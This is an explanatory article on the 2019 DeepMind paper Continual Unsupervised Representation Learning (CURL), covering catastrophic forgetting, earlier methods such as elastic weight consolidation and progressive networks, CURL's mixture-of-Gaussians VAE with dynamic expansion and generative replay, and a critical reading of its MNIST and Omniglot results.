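# Continual Unsupervised Representation Learning (CURL), the 2019 paper co-authored by Raia Hadsell

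## Hadsell's work on forgetting before 2019 and the problem it left

Continual Unsupervised Representation Learning (CURL) is a method for training a neural network on a stream of unlabelled data whose content changes over time, with nothing to mark the changes. The network has to sort the data into clusters, add new clusters when unfamiliar data appear, and keep what it learned from data that no longer arrive. The 2019 paper of the same name has six authors, all at the AI laboratory DeepMind in London: Dushyant Rao, Francesco Visin, Andrei Rusu, Yee Whye Teh, Razvan Pascanu and, last, Raia Hadsell. It lists Rao and Visin as the contacts but does not describe each author's contribution. According to the University of Oxford's record of the paper, NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, accepted it on 4 September 2019 and met in Vancouver from 8 to 14 December. A preprint appeared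 on 31 October. *CURL* (2020), a reinforcement learning method with the same acronym, is unrelated.

### Forgetting, task labels and task boundaries

Continual learning means training one model on data whose distribution changes over time, with the aim of keeping what the model learned earlier. For example, a network learning to recognise handwritten digits might see only images of 0 and 1 for some thousands of training steps, then only 2 and 3 for the rest of training. It should end up recognising all four digits, but an ordinary network's accuracy on 0 and 1 drops sharply once training on 2 and 3 begins. This loss is called catastrophic forgetting. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) explained that training on a new task changes weights, the adjustable numbers that determine the network's output, that the old task still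 depends on.

In *Continual Learning in Complex Environments*, a lecture given after CURL, Hadsell compares training to a tug-of-war. Each training example pulls every weight up or down a little, and the weight moves in the direction of the batch's total pull. If the data are shuffled so that every batch comes from the same mixture of 0s, 1s, 2s and 3s, the pulls eventually balance and the weights settle. Researchers call training on data shuffled this way i.i.d. training, for "independent and identically distributed". If the 0s and 1s are removed, nothing opposes the pulls from the 2s and 3s.

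One way to reduce forgetting is to store the old images and keep mixing them into the training data. Kirkpatrick and colleagues considered this impractical for large numbers of tasks, because the amount of data stored and replayed would grow in proportion to the number of tasks.

Two kinds of extra information make the problem much easier. The task label identifies which task a data point belongs to, such as the 0-or-1 task or the 2-or-3 task. With the label at test time, the network has to choose between only two digits and can use whatever parts it has reserved for that pair. The task boundary is the moment when one task ends and the next begins. A training procedure that receives this signal can stop and protect the old weights before the new data overwrite them. A method that works without labels or boundaries is called task-agnostic. Much of the work before CURL still relied on one or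 the other.

### Three earlier methods

Hadsell and Pascanu had both co-authored three earlier methods against forgetting. Rusu worked on two of them and Teh on one.

Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, took the most drastic route and never let new training touch old weights. The network starts as a single column of layers, which learns the first task. For the second task the method freezes that column and sets up a new one beside it with random weights. Each layer of the new column receives input from the layer below it and also, through lateral connections, from the corresponding layers of all the older columns:

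$$h^{k}_{\ell} = f\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{k-1} U^{k,j}_{\ell}\, h^{j}_{\ell-1} + W^{k}_{\ell}\, h^{k}_{\ell-1}\Big)$$

Here $h^{k}_{\ell}$ is the output of layer $\ell$ in column $k$, and $f$ is a simple nonlinear function. $W$ holds the column's own weights and $U$ the weights of the lateral connections. Training on task $k$ adjusts only the $W$ and $U$ of column $k$, so forgetting is impossible by construction. The new column can still use features from the old ones, or not.

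The experiments used reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, learns to act from rewards alone, in this case video game scores. Rusu and colleagues trained columns on three Atari games (Pong, River Raid and Seaquest) and then measured how well a further column learned each of twelve others. Earlier experience helped in eight of the twelve and hurt in two. Ordinary fine-tuning, which continues training an old network on the new game, helped in five. The drawback is that the number of parameters grows quadratically with the number of columns. The method also needs both kinds of task information, a boundary to add a column and, at test time, the task label to pick the right one. Rusu and colleagues left this limitation to future work.

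Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the method of Kirkpatrick and colleagues, keeps a single network of fixed size. Their preprint dates from December 2016 and the journal version from 2017. Large networks usually have many different settings of the weights that solve a task about equally well, so a good solution to task B probably exists somewhere near the solution already found for task A. EWC searches for it there. While the network trains on B, it minimises

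$$L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - a_i)^2$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on task B. The sum is a penalty for moving each weight $\theta_i$ away from $a_i$, its value at the end of task A. $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. $F_i$ is the weight's Fisher information, a measure of how sensitive the network's output is to that weight. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that anchors the network to its old solution and is stiffer for weights that mattered more to task A.

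The form of the penalty comes from Bayes' rule. The posterior distribution over the weights after task A contains everything that task A's data imply about them, and it can then serve as the prior for task B. The exact posterior is intractable for a neural network, so EWC approximates it with a Gaussian centred on the old values $a_i$, with precision $F_i$ for each weight.

The weighting by $F_i$ mattered. In one series of tasks, each task scrambled the pixels of the MNIST handwritten digits in its own fixed way. A penalty of equal strength on every weight preserved much of the old task but left too little freedom to learn the new one, while EWC allowed the network to do both. In a harder test, an agent played ten Atari games in random order, returning to some of them several times. Each game added at most one point to the total score, awarded for play at human level or above. The total stayed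 below one without EWC, while the agent with EWC learned several games but scored below ten networks trained separately.

In the digit experiments, EWC needed class labels and known task boundaries, since the Fisher information has to be computed when a task ends. The Atari agent needed rewards, but it inferred which game it was playing. It kept a simple statistical model of the screen for each game it had met, plus a blank one. It identified the current game by which model best explained the recent frames, and registered a new game when the blank model fit best. Giving the agent the true task labels instead improved its score only modestly. So the group had a working example of task inference three years before CURL. The CURL paper cites the procedure the agent used, the Forget-Me-Not process, as a precedent for its own rule for adding clusters. Atari games were probably an easy test, though,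 because their screens look so different from one another.

Progressive networks grew too fast, and the accumulating penalties of EWC could leave a network too constrained to learn new tasks. *Progress & Compress* (Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues, 2018) combined the two methods in an architecture with exactly two columns, an active column and a knowledge base. In the "progress" phase, the active column learns the new task without constraint, drawing on the frozen knowledge base through lateral connections. In the "compress" phase, the knowledge base is distilled from the active column by training it to reproduce that column's outputs, while an EWC penalty keeps the knowledge base's weights close to their earlier values. The active column can then be used for the next task.

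The penalty is online EWC, a version of EWC that uses less memory because it keeps a single running total of Fisher values instead of one set per task. The total is updated after task $i$ as $F^*_i = \gamma F^*_{i-1} + F_i$. Because $\gamma$ is below one, the influence of old tasks fades gradually, and Schwarz and colleagues regarded this graceful forgetting as necessary in a network of fixed size.

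They tested the method on 50 alphabets from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, learned one after another. After one pass, Progress and Compress averaged 70.32% accuracy across all the alphabets, against 26.20% for fine-tuning. Much of that gain came from the penalty, since online EWC in a single network reached 69.99%. The second column made a clear difference only when the alphabets were repeated. After five passes, Progress and Compress reached 82.84% and online EWC 79.15%. Progressive networks reached 86.50% after a single pass, but they used 108 million parameters, while Progress and Compress used 659,000.

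Schwarz and colleagues listed five aims for continual learning, the fifth of which was to learn without task labels and ideally without clear boundaries between tasks. Online EWC treats all tasks alike, so it doesn't need labels when it consolidates, but they acknowledged that their method still required knowing when the task changed. They hoped that later work would deal with gradual drift. For supervision, the method used class labels on Omniglot and rewards in the Atari and maze experiments.

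### Hadsell's reasons for working on the problem

Hadsell came to the problem of forgetting through robotics. Her doctorate at New York University was on vision for off-road mobile robots. In a July 2018 interview, the Google Cloud Platform Podcast's *Robotics, Navigation, and Reinforcement Learning with Raia Hadsell*, she recalled wanting robots that could find their way through forests and shrubbery rather than along marked roads. The robots collected data as they drove and immediately trained a network on it, which she said "required adapting over time". She contrasted this with standard supervised learning, which depends on a data set that "stays exactly the same".

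Hadsell returned to the same contrast in her talks from these years. In a 2017 invited talk at the machine learning conference ICML, *Towards Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, she called for moving beyond Atari games to environments with real-world variability and complex task structure. She was more explicit about forgetting in her abstract for an undated Oxford talk, *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Complex Environments*, where she wrote that the problem becomes more relevant as the field moves from static datasets to systems that learn online from sequential experience. For a talk at Imperial College London, she reused the opening sentence of the progressive networks paper, which describes learning sequences of tasks without forgetting as "a key obstacle" to human-level intelligence.

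According to a July 2019 talk page (SlidesLive, 2019), Hadsell's research focused on continual learning for agents and robots. The same page is the source for the problem she faced, which is that reinforcement learning can reach superhuman performance on single tasks but often cannot carry it over to further tasks, especially when they come in sequence. Most of this material concerns agents that act for reward, but she had also worked on learning without labels. The vision system in her doctoral work was self-supervised, meaning that it derived its training signal from its own data.

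### The gap CURL set out to fill

The CURL paper opens with the example of infants, who learn to interact with objects without specified tasks. They learn things in sequence without forgetting the earlier ones. What they see resembles what they saw just before, and they get very little explicit teaching. Rao and colleagues argue that a robot in the real world should be able to learn under the same conditions. Most existing methods could not, because they required task labels and boundaries, and often a class label for every data point.

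CURL's problem setting is "unsupervised" in two senses. The learner gets no information about tasks, and there may be no well-defined tasks. It also gets no class labels, target values or rewards. It can still learn a representation, a compact description of each input that captures the structure of the data, such as which images show the same digit.

Rao and colleagues concede that these look like separate difficulties. They treat them together because a learner without labels has to capture all the fundamental properties of the data, not just those that one task rewards, and this might in turn encourage particular ways of handling task boundaries. This is more a hunch than an argument, and they word it cautiously. Elsewhere in the paper they give a firmer link, which is that class labels leak information about the task. In the digit example, the first image labelled "2" shows that the 0-or-1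 task is over. A method said to work without task labels can therefore recover them from the class labels, and this is hard to rule out in an experiment unless the class labels are removed.

Other groups had already done without some of these aids. According to Rao and colleagues, a 2018 method by Zeno and colleagues could handle blurred task boundaries, but only on supervised tasks, where it could exploit this leak. Achille and colleagues, also in 2018, had learned from a sequence of datasets without class labels, but their method relied on abrupt shifts between datasets. Nobody in this survey had dropped the labels, the boundaries and the supervision all at once.

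Smith, Baer and colleagues separately proposed a setting similar to CURL's in *Unsupervised Progressive Learning and the STAM Architecture*, a preprint first posted in April 2019. Their learner also receives an unlabelled stream whose distribution changes, with the added condition that it sees each example only once. Rao and colleagues credit them with the suggestion. In a later version of the preprint, Smith and colleagues name CURL as the closest prior work but point out that it does not have to process its data in a single pass.

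## How the CURL model works

CURL extends the variational autoencoder (VAE), a neural network design that Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced in 2013 for learning from unlabelled data. A VAE has an encoder, which compresses an image into a short vector of numbers $z$, and a decoder, which turns $z$ back into an image. The set of all possible vectors is the latent space. In CURL's MNIST experiments an image has 784 pixels and $z$ has 32 numbers, so the network can rebuild the image only by using regularities in the data, such as the continuity of pen strokes. The encoder outputs a Gaussian distribution over $z$, with a mean and a spread for each of the 32 numbers, and training draws $z$ at random from it. A penalty keeps these Gaussians close to one fixed Gaussian, the prior. Because of the random draws and the penalty, neighbouring vectors decode to similar images, and decoding a $z$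 drawn from the prior gives a new image that resembles the training data.

CURL uses a mixture of Gaussians as the prior over its latent space, so that different kinds of image can occupy different regions. With a single Gaussian prior, digits of every kind share one region.

### The generative model

Rao and colleagues define the model by the way it generates an image:

$$y \sim \mathrm{Cat}(\pi), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_z(y), \sigma_z^2(y)\big), \qquad x \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}\big(\mu_x(z)\big)$$

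The variable $y$ is the number of a mixture component, drawn from $K$ components with equal probability. Each component has its own Gaussian in the latent space, and $z$ comes from the Gaussian of the component drawn. The decoder then converts $z$ into a probability for each pixel of the image $x$ to be on or off. The joint probability is the product of the three steps:

$$p(x,y,z) = p(y)\,p(z \mid y)\,p(x \mid z)$$

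If component 1 holds the 0s and component 2 holds the 1s, then $y$ records which digit an image shows, and $z$ records details such as its slant and thickness. The model does not force components to match digits one to one, so a digit with two common shapes may take up two components, and two similar digits may share one. The paper calls $y$ the task variable, but in most of its experiments "cluster" would describe it better.

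To represent an image, the model has to run this process backwards and find the $y$ and $z$ that probably produced it. The exact answer is intractable, so CURL approximates it with

$$q(y,z \mid x) = q(y \mid x)\,q(z \mid x,y)$$

All images pass through the same encoder layers, which feed an output layer and $K$ small output heads, one per component. The output layer gives $q(y \mid x)$, a probability distribution over the components. Head $k$ gives the mean and spread of $z$ assuming that the image belongs to component $k$. All the components share a single decoder.

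CURL has the same generative process as Variational Deep Embedding (VaDE), a clustering method that Jiang and colleagues published in 2017. The two methods differ in how they infer $y$ and $z$ from an image. VaDE treats $y$ and $z$ as independent given the image, so its encoder produces one Gaussian for $z$ regardless of the component. If a scrawl could be a 4 or a 9, VaDE has to find one region of the latent space that suits both readings, whereas CURL's encoder can give it one location among the 4s and another among the 9s, with a probability for each. Rao and colleagues argue that this lets one latent space capture both uncertainty between classes and variation within a class. VaDE was also designed for i.i.d. training and has no means of adding clusters or protecting old ones.

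### The training objective

Training should make the model give high probability to the images it receives. The log-probability $\log p(x)$ is itself intractable, so CURL, like any VAE, maximises a quantity that can never exceed it, the evidence lower bound (ELBO). With one random draw $\tilde z^{(k)}$ from each component's head, the bound is approximately

$$\mathcal{L} \approx \sum_{k=1}^{K} q(y{=}k \mid x)\Big[\log p(x \mid \tilde z^{(k)}) - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x, y{=}k)\,\|\,p(z \mid y{=}k)\big)\Big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(y \mid x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)$$

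KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another and is zero when they are identical. Inside the square brackets, the reconstruction term $\log p(x \mid \tilde z^{(k)})$ is high when the decoder rebuilds the image well from component $k$'s version of $z$. The per-component regulariser after it penalises a head for placing the image far from that component's Gaussian. Together, these two terms form a bound for one component, and the sum averages the bounds, weighted by $q(y \mid x)$. The last term, the categorical regulariser, penalises $q(y \mid x)$ for departing from the uniform prior.

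A small invented example shows how the terms combine. Suppose the model has two components and receives two images, A and B.

| | $q(y \mid x)$ | Component bounds | Weighted average | Categorical regulariser | ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.9, 0.1 | −90, −170 | −98.0 | −0.37 | −98.4 |
| Image B | 0.6, 0.4 | −230, −260 | −242.0 | −0.02 | −242.0 |

Component 1 fits image A well. Spread over 784 pixels, a bound of −98.4 is equivalent to assigning each pixel's correct value a probability of about 88%. For image B the probability is about 73%, and neither component fits it well.

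The same example shows why the model forms clusters without labels. The categorical regulariser favours spreading an image across components, since its penalty is zero when all components are equally likely. But with two components the penalty can never exceed $\ln 2$, or 0.69. If the encoder assigned image A entirely to component 1, the weighted average would rise from −98 to −90, while the penalty would grow by only about 0.3. Training therefore pushes A towards component 1. An image can remain split between components only if all of them explain it about equally well.

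To compute the sum over components, the decoder must rebuild every image once for each component. The work per training step therefore grows with $K$, though the number of parameters hardly does, as the layer sizes below show. One NeurIPS reviewer asked about the algorithm's time complexity, and another asked why the bound uses only one draw of $z$ per component. More draws are possible, and the paper cites the importance-weighted autoencoder, an earlier variant of the VAE, as a way to use them. Each extra draw would require another round of decoding for every component.

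### Adding a component

A learner that doesn't know what data will arrive cannot set the number of clusters in advance. CURL starts with few components and adds one whenever enough poorly modelled images have accumulated, which Rao and colleagues call dynamic expansion. They cite as precedents the Forget-Me-Not process and the Dirichlet process, a statistical model in which the number of clusters grows with the data.

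The rule uses the ELBO in place of the log-probability of an image. Any training image whose ELBO falls below a threshold $c_{\text{new}}$ goes into a buffer. With the threshold at −200, image B enters the buffer and image A does not. The probabilities $q(y \mid x)$ alone would not be enough to select images for the buffer. Because they must sum to one, they indicate which existing component suits an image best, but not whether any of them suits it well. An image unlike anything in the training data might still receive 0.99 for one component.

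When the buffer holds 100 images, the figure Rao and colleagues gave in their response to the reviewers, expansion begins. The method first looks for the existing component closest to the buffered images, by adding up the probabilities that the encoder assigns to each component over the whole buffer:

$$k^* = \arg\max_k \sum_{x \in D_{\text{new}}} q(y{=}k \mid x)$$

If all 100 images were like B, the probabilities would add up to 60 for component 1 and 40 for component 2. Component 1 would have the larger total, so the new component 3 would start as an exact copy of it, with the same Gaussian, the same output head and the same weights for its entry in $q(y \mid x)$. The encoder would at first give the copy and the original equal probability for every image. For image B, the probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 would become 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375.

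A small fixed number of training steps on the buffer then pulls the copy away from the original. These steps use what Rao and colleagues call the component-constrained loss (as written here, training maximises it):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}} = \log p(x \mid \tilde z^{(y_{\text{obs}})}, y{=}y_{\text{obs}}) - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x, y{=}y_{\text{obs}})\,\|\,p(z \mid y{=}y_{\text{obs}})\big) + \log q(y{=}y_{\text{obs}} \mid x)$$

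Here $y_{\text{obs}}$ is a component specified in advance, in this case the new one. The objective no longer averages over all components, so only the new component models the buffered images. The last term trains the encoder to assign those images to the new component. After this tuning, ordinary training resumes, and 100 steps must pass before the next expansion. The pause presumably gives the new component time to fit the unfamiliar data before more images of the same kind can trigger another expansion.

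The first two terms of this loss have a standard justification, since they form a lower bound on the log-probability of the image given its component. The third is the usual loss for training a classifier. It has to be added separately because, once $y$ is known, nothing in the bound would train the encoder to predict it. One reviewer found the loss "rather intuitively motivated" and wanted more detail on where it came from. The same loss also allows CURL to learn from class labels where these exist, with the label replacing $y_{\text{obs}}$.

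A reviewer asked how Rao and colleagues had chosen the threshold, whether they had tuned it and what a low value would do. They replied that lower thresholds produce more components, whereas in the published paper higher thresholds produce more. The likely reason for the contradiction is a change of sign. The submitted version, which the reviewer quoted, set the threshold at 100 on the *negative* log-likelihood and counted images scoring above it as badly modelled, so lowering the threshold would count more images as badly modelled. The published version uses the log-likelihood itself, so raising the threshold has the same effect. In both versions, the threshold controls how finely the model divides its data, and someone has to choose it. In the example, a threshold of −80 would send even image A to the buffer, while one of −250 would leave both images to the existing components.

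The reviewer who had queried the loss also doubted that copying made sense when a new class is very different from all the earlier ones, and asked whether the authors had tried a random start. The published paper kept the copying rule and justified it as a way to encourage forward transfer, the use of earlier learning to speed up later learning. A new concept starts from the nearest one the model already has. For an unfamiliar class, even the nearest component may be very different. This probably does limited harm, because the copy only supplies starting values and the tuning steps then adjust every weight in the network. A random start has its own drawback, since an untrained head would send images to parts of the latent space that the decoder has never learned to decode.

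Expansion adds few parameters. For MNIST, the shared encoder has four layers of 1,200, 600, 300 and 150 units, and the decoder has two layers of 500. A new head needs 64 outputs, a mean and a spread for each of the 32 numbers in $z$. Each output has 150 weights, one for each unit in the layer below, and one constant, so the head has 64 × 151 = 9,664 parameters. The new entry in $q(y \mid x)$ adds 151 and the component's own Gaussian adds 64, for a total of 9,879. The shared layers contain about 1.89 million parameters in the encoder and 0.66 million in the decoder. These totals agree with the paper's round figures of $10^4$ per component and $2.5 \times 10^6$ for the rest. Each expansion enlarges the network by about 0.4%, whereas a progressive network would add a whole new column.

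In exchange, CURL loses the protection against forgetting that frozen weights provide. A new component gives new data its own region of the latent space, but all the components share encoder layers and a decoder. Training only on the digits 2 and 3 can therefore still ruin the components for 0 and 1.

### Replaying generated images

CURL counters forgetting with a form of generative replay. Shin and colleagues introduced deep generative replay in *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay* (2017) to rehearse old data without storing them. They trained an image generator alongside a classifier. When a new task arrived, the old generator produced images resembling the earlier data, the old classifier labelled them, and a new generator and classifier trained on these together with the new task's real data. In Hadsell's tug-of-war analogy, the generated 0s and 1s restore the pull that was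 lost when the real ones were gone.

CURL's decoder can already produce images from any component, whereas Shin and colleagues had to add a generator to a classification system. Rao and colleagues say that other protections against forgetting, including EWC, could easily be adapted to the model, and that they chose replay because it proved simple and effective.

Their version, mixture generative replay (MGR), keeps a snapshot, a frozen copy of the model from an earlier point in training. Training alternates between a batch of real images from the current stream and a batch of images that the snapshot generates:

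$$y_{\text{gen}} \sim \pi(y), \qquad z_{\text{gen}} \sim p_{\theta_{\text{prev}}}(z \mid y_{\text{gen}}), \qquad x_{\text{gen}} \sim p_{\theta_{\text{prev}}}(x \mid z_{\text{gen}})$$

The subscript $\theta_{\text{prev}}$ denotes the snapshot's parameters. Generating images requires only the snapshot's Gaussians and decoder, which together have about 660,000 parameters for MNIST plus 64 per component.

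MGR draws components from a distribution $\pi(y)$ proportional to how much the model has used each one, instead of from the generative model's uniform prior. The uniform prior would draw every component equally often, including those that have hardly ever explained a real image. Such components have had little training, so their samples tend to be poor, and replaying them would teach the current model to reproduce poor images. To track usage, MGR averages $q(y \mid x)$ over the batch at every training step and adds the result to a running count for each component. If component 1 has accumulated 3,000 after 4,000 steps and component 2 has accumulated 1,000, the snapshot will draw component 1 for 75% of the replayed images and component 2 for 25%, instead of 50% each. Replay therefore follows the proportions of the past stream, which means that a rare class gets little rehearsal even if it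 is important.

MGR trains the model on replayed images but doesn't specify which component each image should belong to. A replayed 0 that came from component 1 may, after further training, fit component 4 just as well. The model would still represent 0s adequately, but its clusters would no longer have the same meaning. Rao and colleagues' self-supervised variant, SMGR, prevents this. The snapshot generated each image from a known component, $y_{\text{gen}}$, which can therefore serve as a label. SMGR replaces $y_{\text{obs}}$ with $y_{\text{gen}}$ in the component-constrained loss, training the current model to assign each replayed image to the component it came from. This can also preserve errors in the snapshot's clusters. If component 1 had grouped some 4s with 9s, SMGR would train the model to keep them together.

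### When to take the snapshot

A snapshot can only replay what the model had learned by the time the snapshot was taken, so the timing matters. Rao and colleagues consider taking snapshots either at fixed intervals or immediately before each expansion.

Taking snapshots at fixed intervals requires no task labels or boundaries, but choosing a good interval requires knowing in advance how long each task lasts. Suppose each digit occupies the stream for 10,000 steps. Snapshots every 10,000 steps would capture the model at the end of each digit. With an interval of 15,000 steps, the first snapshot would come halfway through the second digit. By then the model would have trained for 5,000 steps with no protection against forgetting the first digit, and the snapshot would preserve a model that had already forgotten part of it. Very short intervals give flaws in the generated images more chances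 to accumulate, because each new snapshot has learned partly from images generated by the previous one.

Taking a snapshot before each expansion requires no such knowledge, because a full buffer triggers it. The buffer fills when the stream contains data the model explains badly, which is a reasonable sign that the distribution has shifted. If the stream switches abruptly from 1s to 2s, most of the new images should immediately fall below the threshold and fill the buffer before the model has trained much on 2s. The snapshot then preserves most of what the model learned about 0s and 1s. This option also avoids the need to tune a snapshot interval.

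The threshold $c_{\text{new}}$ now determines both when the model grows and when it takes a snapshot for replay. This can fail when a new class resembles an old one. If the existing components explain 9s tolerably well because they have already learned 4s, few 9s will enter the buffer, and the method will take no snapshot. The current model will keep learning from the real 9s, but replay will contain none until a later class triggers an expansion. The protection against forgetting is therefore only as reliable as the ELBO is at detecting unfamiliar data, which later work on likelihood and novelty gave reason to doubt.

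## What the 2019 experiments showed

Rao and colleagues tested CURL on two standard handwriting datasets. MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of the ten digits. Omniglot has 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, and 20 people drew each character once. The classes for Omniglot were the alphabets, so an ideal cluster would contain all the letters of one alphabet, such as Greek, rather than all the drawings of one letter.

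In the main experiments, the model trained for 100,000 steps on classes presented one after another. Divided equally, that gives 10,000 steps for each digit or 2,000 for each alphabet. The model trained only on the images, and the researchers used the class labels afterward to score the results. They ran the experiments with five random seeds, which determine random elements such as the network's starting weights.

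### How the group measured success

*Continual Unsupervised Representation Learning (CURL)* measures cluster accuracy by assigning each mixture component the most common class among its images and counting its other images as errors. For example, a component with 60 images of a 4 and 40 of a 9 is labeled "4", so 60 of its 100 images count as correct. The group also calls this measure purity in the code it released with the paper.

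The other measure, k-NN error, uses only the latent space, not the components. The encoder turns every image into a vector, and each test image gets the most common class among its $k$ nearest labelled neighbours. The error is the share of test images that get the wrong class, called the 10-NN error when $k = 10$.

Cluster accuracy tends to rise with the number of components, even if the model has not learned anything more. Suppose the mixed component above splits in two, with fifty 4s and ten 9s in one part and ten 4s and thirty 9s in the other. The first part still counts as "4" and the second now counts as "9", so 80 images are classified correctly instead of 60. A useless split, with thirty 4s and twenty 9s in each part, leaves the score at 60. No split can lower the score, because both parts could keep the old class. A model with a separate component for every image would score 100%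 without grouping anything. Cluster accuracies are therefore hard to compare unless the models have similar numbers of components.

Both measures also allow one kind of forgetting. They reflect how well the final model separates the digits, not whether its clusters kept their meaning during training. A classifier trained with labels has to keep using its output "0" for zeros, but CURL's components get their classes only at the end. A component can therefore switch from 0s to 6s during training without lowering either score, provided that the 0s end up together elsewhere.

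### Dynamic expansion

The clearest result in the paper is the benefit of dynamic expansion. On MNIST, a model that started with a fixed set of 25 components reached 51% cluster accuracy, while one that grew to 25 by expansion reached 77%. Since both models ended with the same number of components, the measure's bias toward models with more components can't explain the difference.

One possible reason is that the training objective's categorical regulariser favours using all components equally, while the first images in the sequence are all 0s. A model that starts with 25 components can spread the 0s over many of them, leaving no unused part of the latent space for the 1s. Expansion avoids this by adding components only when unfamiliar images arrive.

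Rao and colleagues also varied the threshold that triggers expansion. The number of components then ranged from 12 to 71, and cluster accuracy reached 84%. This accuracy is weaker evidence because 71 components amount to about seven for each digit, and some of the improvement over 77% would be expected from the finer division alone. The range of components does show how strongly the model's size depends on the threshold.

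### Replay and the timing of snapshots

The replay experiments matter more for the paper's main goal of learning without being told when the data change. They compared different schedules for taking snapshots in mixture generative replay (MGR). A snapshot is a frozen copy of the model that generates the replayed images. All the results are for MNIST with the digits presented in sequence.

| When the model takes a snapshot | Depends on knowing when classes change | Cluster accuracy |
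|---|---|---|
| Never (no replay) | No | 45.35% |
| Every 1,000 steps | No | 49.14% |
| Before each expansion | No | 57.76% |
| Every 10,000 steps, at each class change | Yes | 77.74% |

The benefit of generative replay in this experiment depended heavily on the schedule. Replay added 32 percentage points when it happened at the right moments, but fewer than four on a schedule ten times as frequent. The frequent schedule produces about 100 snapshots over the whole run instead of ten, so by the time the 9s arrive, the replayed 0s have been through some 80 generations of copying, each of which can add flaws.

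A task-agnostic learner could not have chosen the best schedule, because its interval matches the time each digit spent in the stream. The fair figure for CURL in the paper's setting is therefore 57.76%, from snapshots taken before the model expands, which it does when it detects unfamiliar data.

Snapshots before expansion recover less than half of the performance gained by taking snapshots at class changes, though Rao and colleagues write that they "largely" recover it. Snapshots at class changes raise cluster accuracy by 32.4 points over no replay, while snapshots before expansion raise it by 12.4 points, or 38% as much. The share recovered is also below half for 10-NN error. Snapshots before expansion still improve on both no replay and the badly chosen fixed interval, and they don't require anyone to pick an interval.

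The self-supervised variant, SMGR, did worse than plain MGR, perhaps because it preserved errors in the snapshot's clusters. The choice of measures may also have put SMGR at a disadvantage, since it is designed to keep the meaning of each component stable, which neither cluster accuracy nor k-NN error measures.

Average accuracy over the ten digits hides some variation. The submitted version of the paper plotted accuracy for each digit during training, and a reviewer noticed that accuracy on the 5s never exceeded 50–60%. The same reviewer asked why accuracy on the 1s declined over time when accuracy on the 0s did not. Similarity between digits is a plausible cause of both. A 5 shares its lower half with a 3, which the model has already learned when the 5s arrive, so too few 5s may have entered the buffer to trigger an expansion. A 1 can look like a 7, which comes later and could pull the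 1s away from their component, whereas few digits look like a 0.

### A benchmark with a larger latent space

In a different experiment, sequential training appeared to hurt CURL's performance very little. Rao and colleagues gave CURL a larger latent space and compared its k-NN error with that of earlier unsupervised methods. With i.i.d. training, where every batch mixes all ten digits, CURL's 10-NN error was 4.23%. With the digits in sequence and snapshots taken before each expansion, it was 4.50%, which is 27 more mistakes on 10,000 test images.

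On the same benchmark, finding the ten nearest neighbours directly in the raw pixels, with no learning, gives an error of 3.44%, which is better than CURL under either kind of training. This baseline is a reason to be cautious about concluding that CURL had nearly solved the problem.

Rao and colleagues consider this comparison unfair, and there is a reasonable case for that view. A raw image has 784 numbers, while CURL represents it with far fewer, and one purpose of a representation is to be compact. MNIST is also well suited to comparing raw pixels because its digits are centred and scaled to a standard size, so two images of the same digit tend to overlap closely. In photographs, the same object can appear anywhere in the frame and in any light, so nearest neighbours in pixel space are much less useful.

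The baseline also affects how to read the 4.50%. The pixels already separate the digits well, so an encoder can get a low k-NN error by roughly preserving the distances between images. It might still do so after losing much of what it had learned about the early digits. The gap between sequential and i.i.d. training could therefore be small on this measure even with substantial forgetting in the clusters. A small gap is good evidence that the encoder remained usable for all ten digits, but weaker evidence that the model retained what it had learned about them.

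The two results can both be right. After sequential training, the images of each digit still lie near one another in the latent space, so a procedure with access to labels can tell the digits apart. The model's own division of that space into components is much less accurate, and without labels it would have to rely on those components.

### Gradual change

Rao and colleagues tested CURL without task boundaries by gradually replacing each digit with the next during training. There is then no correct time to take a snapshot of the model, and only the snapshot schedule based on expansion still makes sense.

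Cluster accuracy was 64.93%, higher than the 57.76% with abrupt changes. It would be a mistake to conclude that gradual change is easier for CURL, because the model ended with 50 components under gradual change and 35 under abrupt change. The additional 15 could account for some or all of the seven points. (The paper's appendix gives a maximum of 25 components, which can't have applied to either of these runs.)

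The safer conclusion is that performance did not collapse without boundaries between tasks. Elastic weight consolidation in its original form could not offer this, since it has to be told when a task ends. Of all the experiments in the paper, this one is closest to a robot moving from place to place as its surroundings gradually change.

### Omniglot

On Omniglot, CURL reached a cluster accuracy of about 13%, and replay did not improve it. Guessing among 50 equally common classes would give 2%, so the model had learned some structure, but little that corresponds to alphabets.

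A reviewer of the paper asked why the accuracy was so low and wrote that it was "difficult to draw any conclusions" from a method with such a high error. The accuracy is probably low partly because each class is an alphabet, whose letters need not look alike. A model that groups images by appearance will tend to put handwritten 2s together, since they look more or less the same. But a Latin O is closer to a Greek omicron than to a Latin K, so a model could cluster the characters sensibly by shape and still score badly. Each alphabet also gets only 2,000 training steps, a fifth of what each digit gets in MNIST.

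Whatever the cause, the experiment is a weak test of forgetting. Replay protects clusters that the model has already formed. If the model never formed clusters for the early alphabets, replay has little to protect, and the scores will be about the same with or without it. The paper's quantitative evidence that CURL resists forgetting without labels therefore comes almost entirely from MNIST.

### Learning with labels

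Few existing methods could run in CURL's unsupervised setting, so Rao and colleagues also adapted CURL to Split MNIST, a supervised benchmark on which others had published results. The benchmark divides the ten digits into five tasks of two digits each. In the version called incremental class learning, the model trains on the tasks one after another and must then classify test images among all ten digits, without any indication of which task an image comes from.

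| Method | Protection against forgetting | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic weight consolidation | Penalty on changes to important weights | 20.01% |
| Deep generative replay | Replay of generated images | 91.24% |
| CURL, supervised version | Replay of generated images | 92.59% |
| iCARL | Replay of stored real images | 94.57% |

Elastic weight consolidation scored what a network would get by recognising only the last two digits, which make up about a fifth of the test set. While the network trains on 8s and 9s, "0" is never the right answer, so the network learns to stop giving it. The method's penalty on changing weights did not prevent this, although it had worked well on the scrambled digits in the original 2016 paper, where every task used all ten classes.

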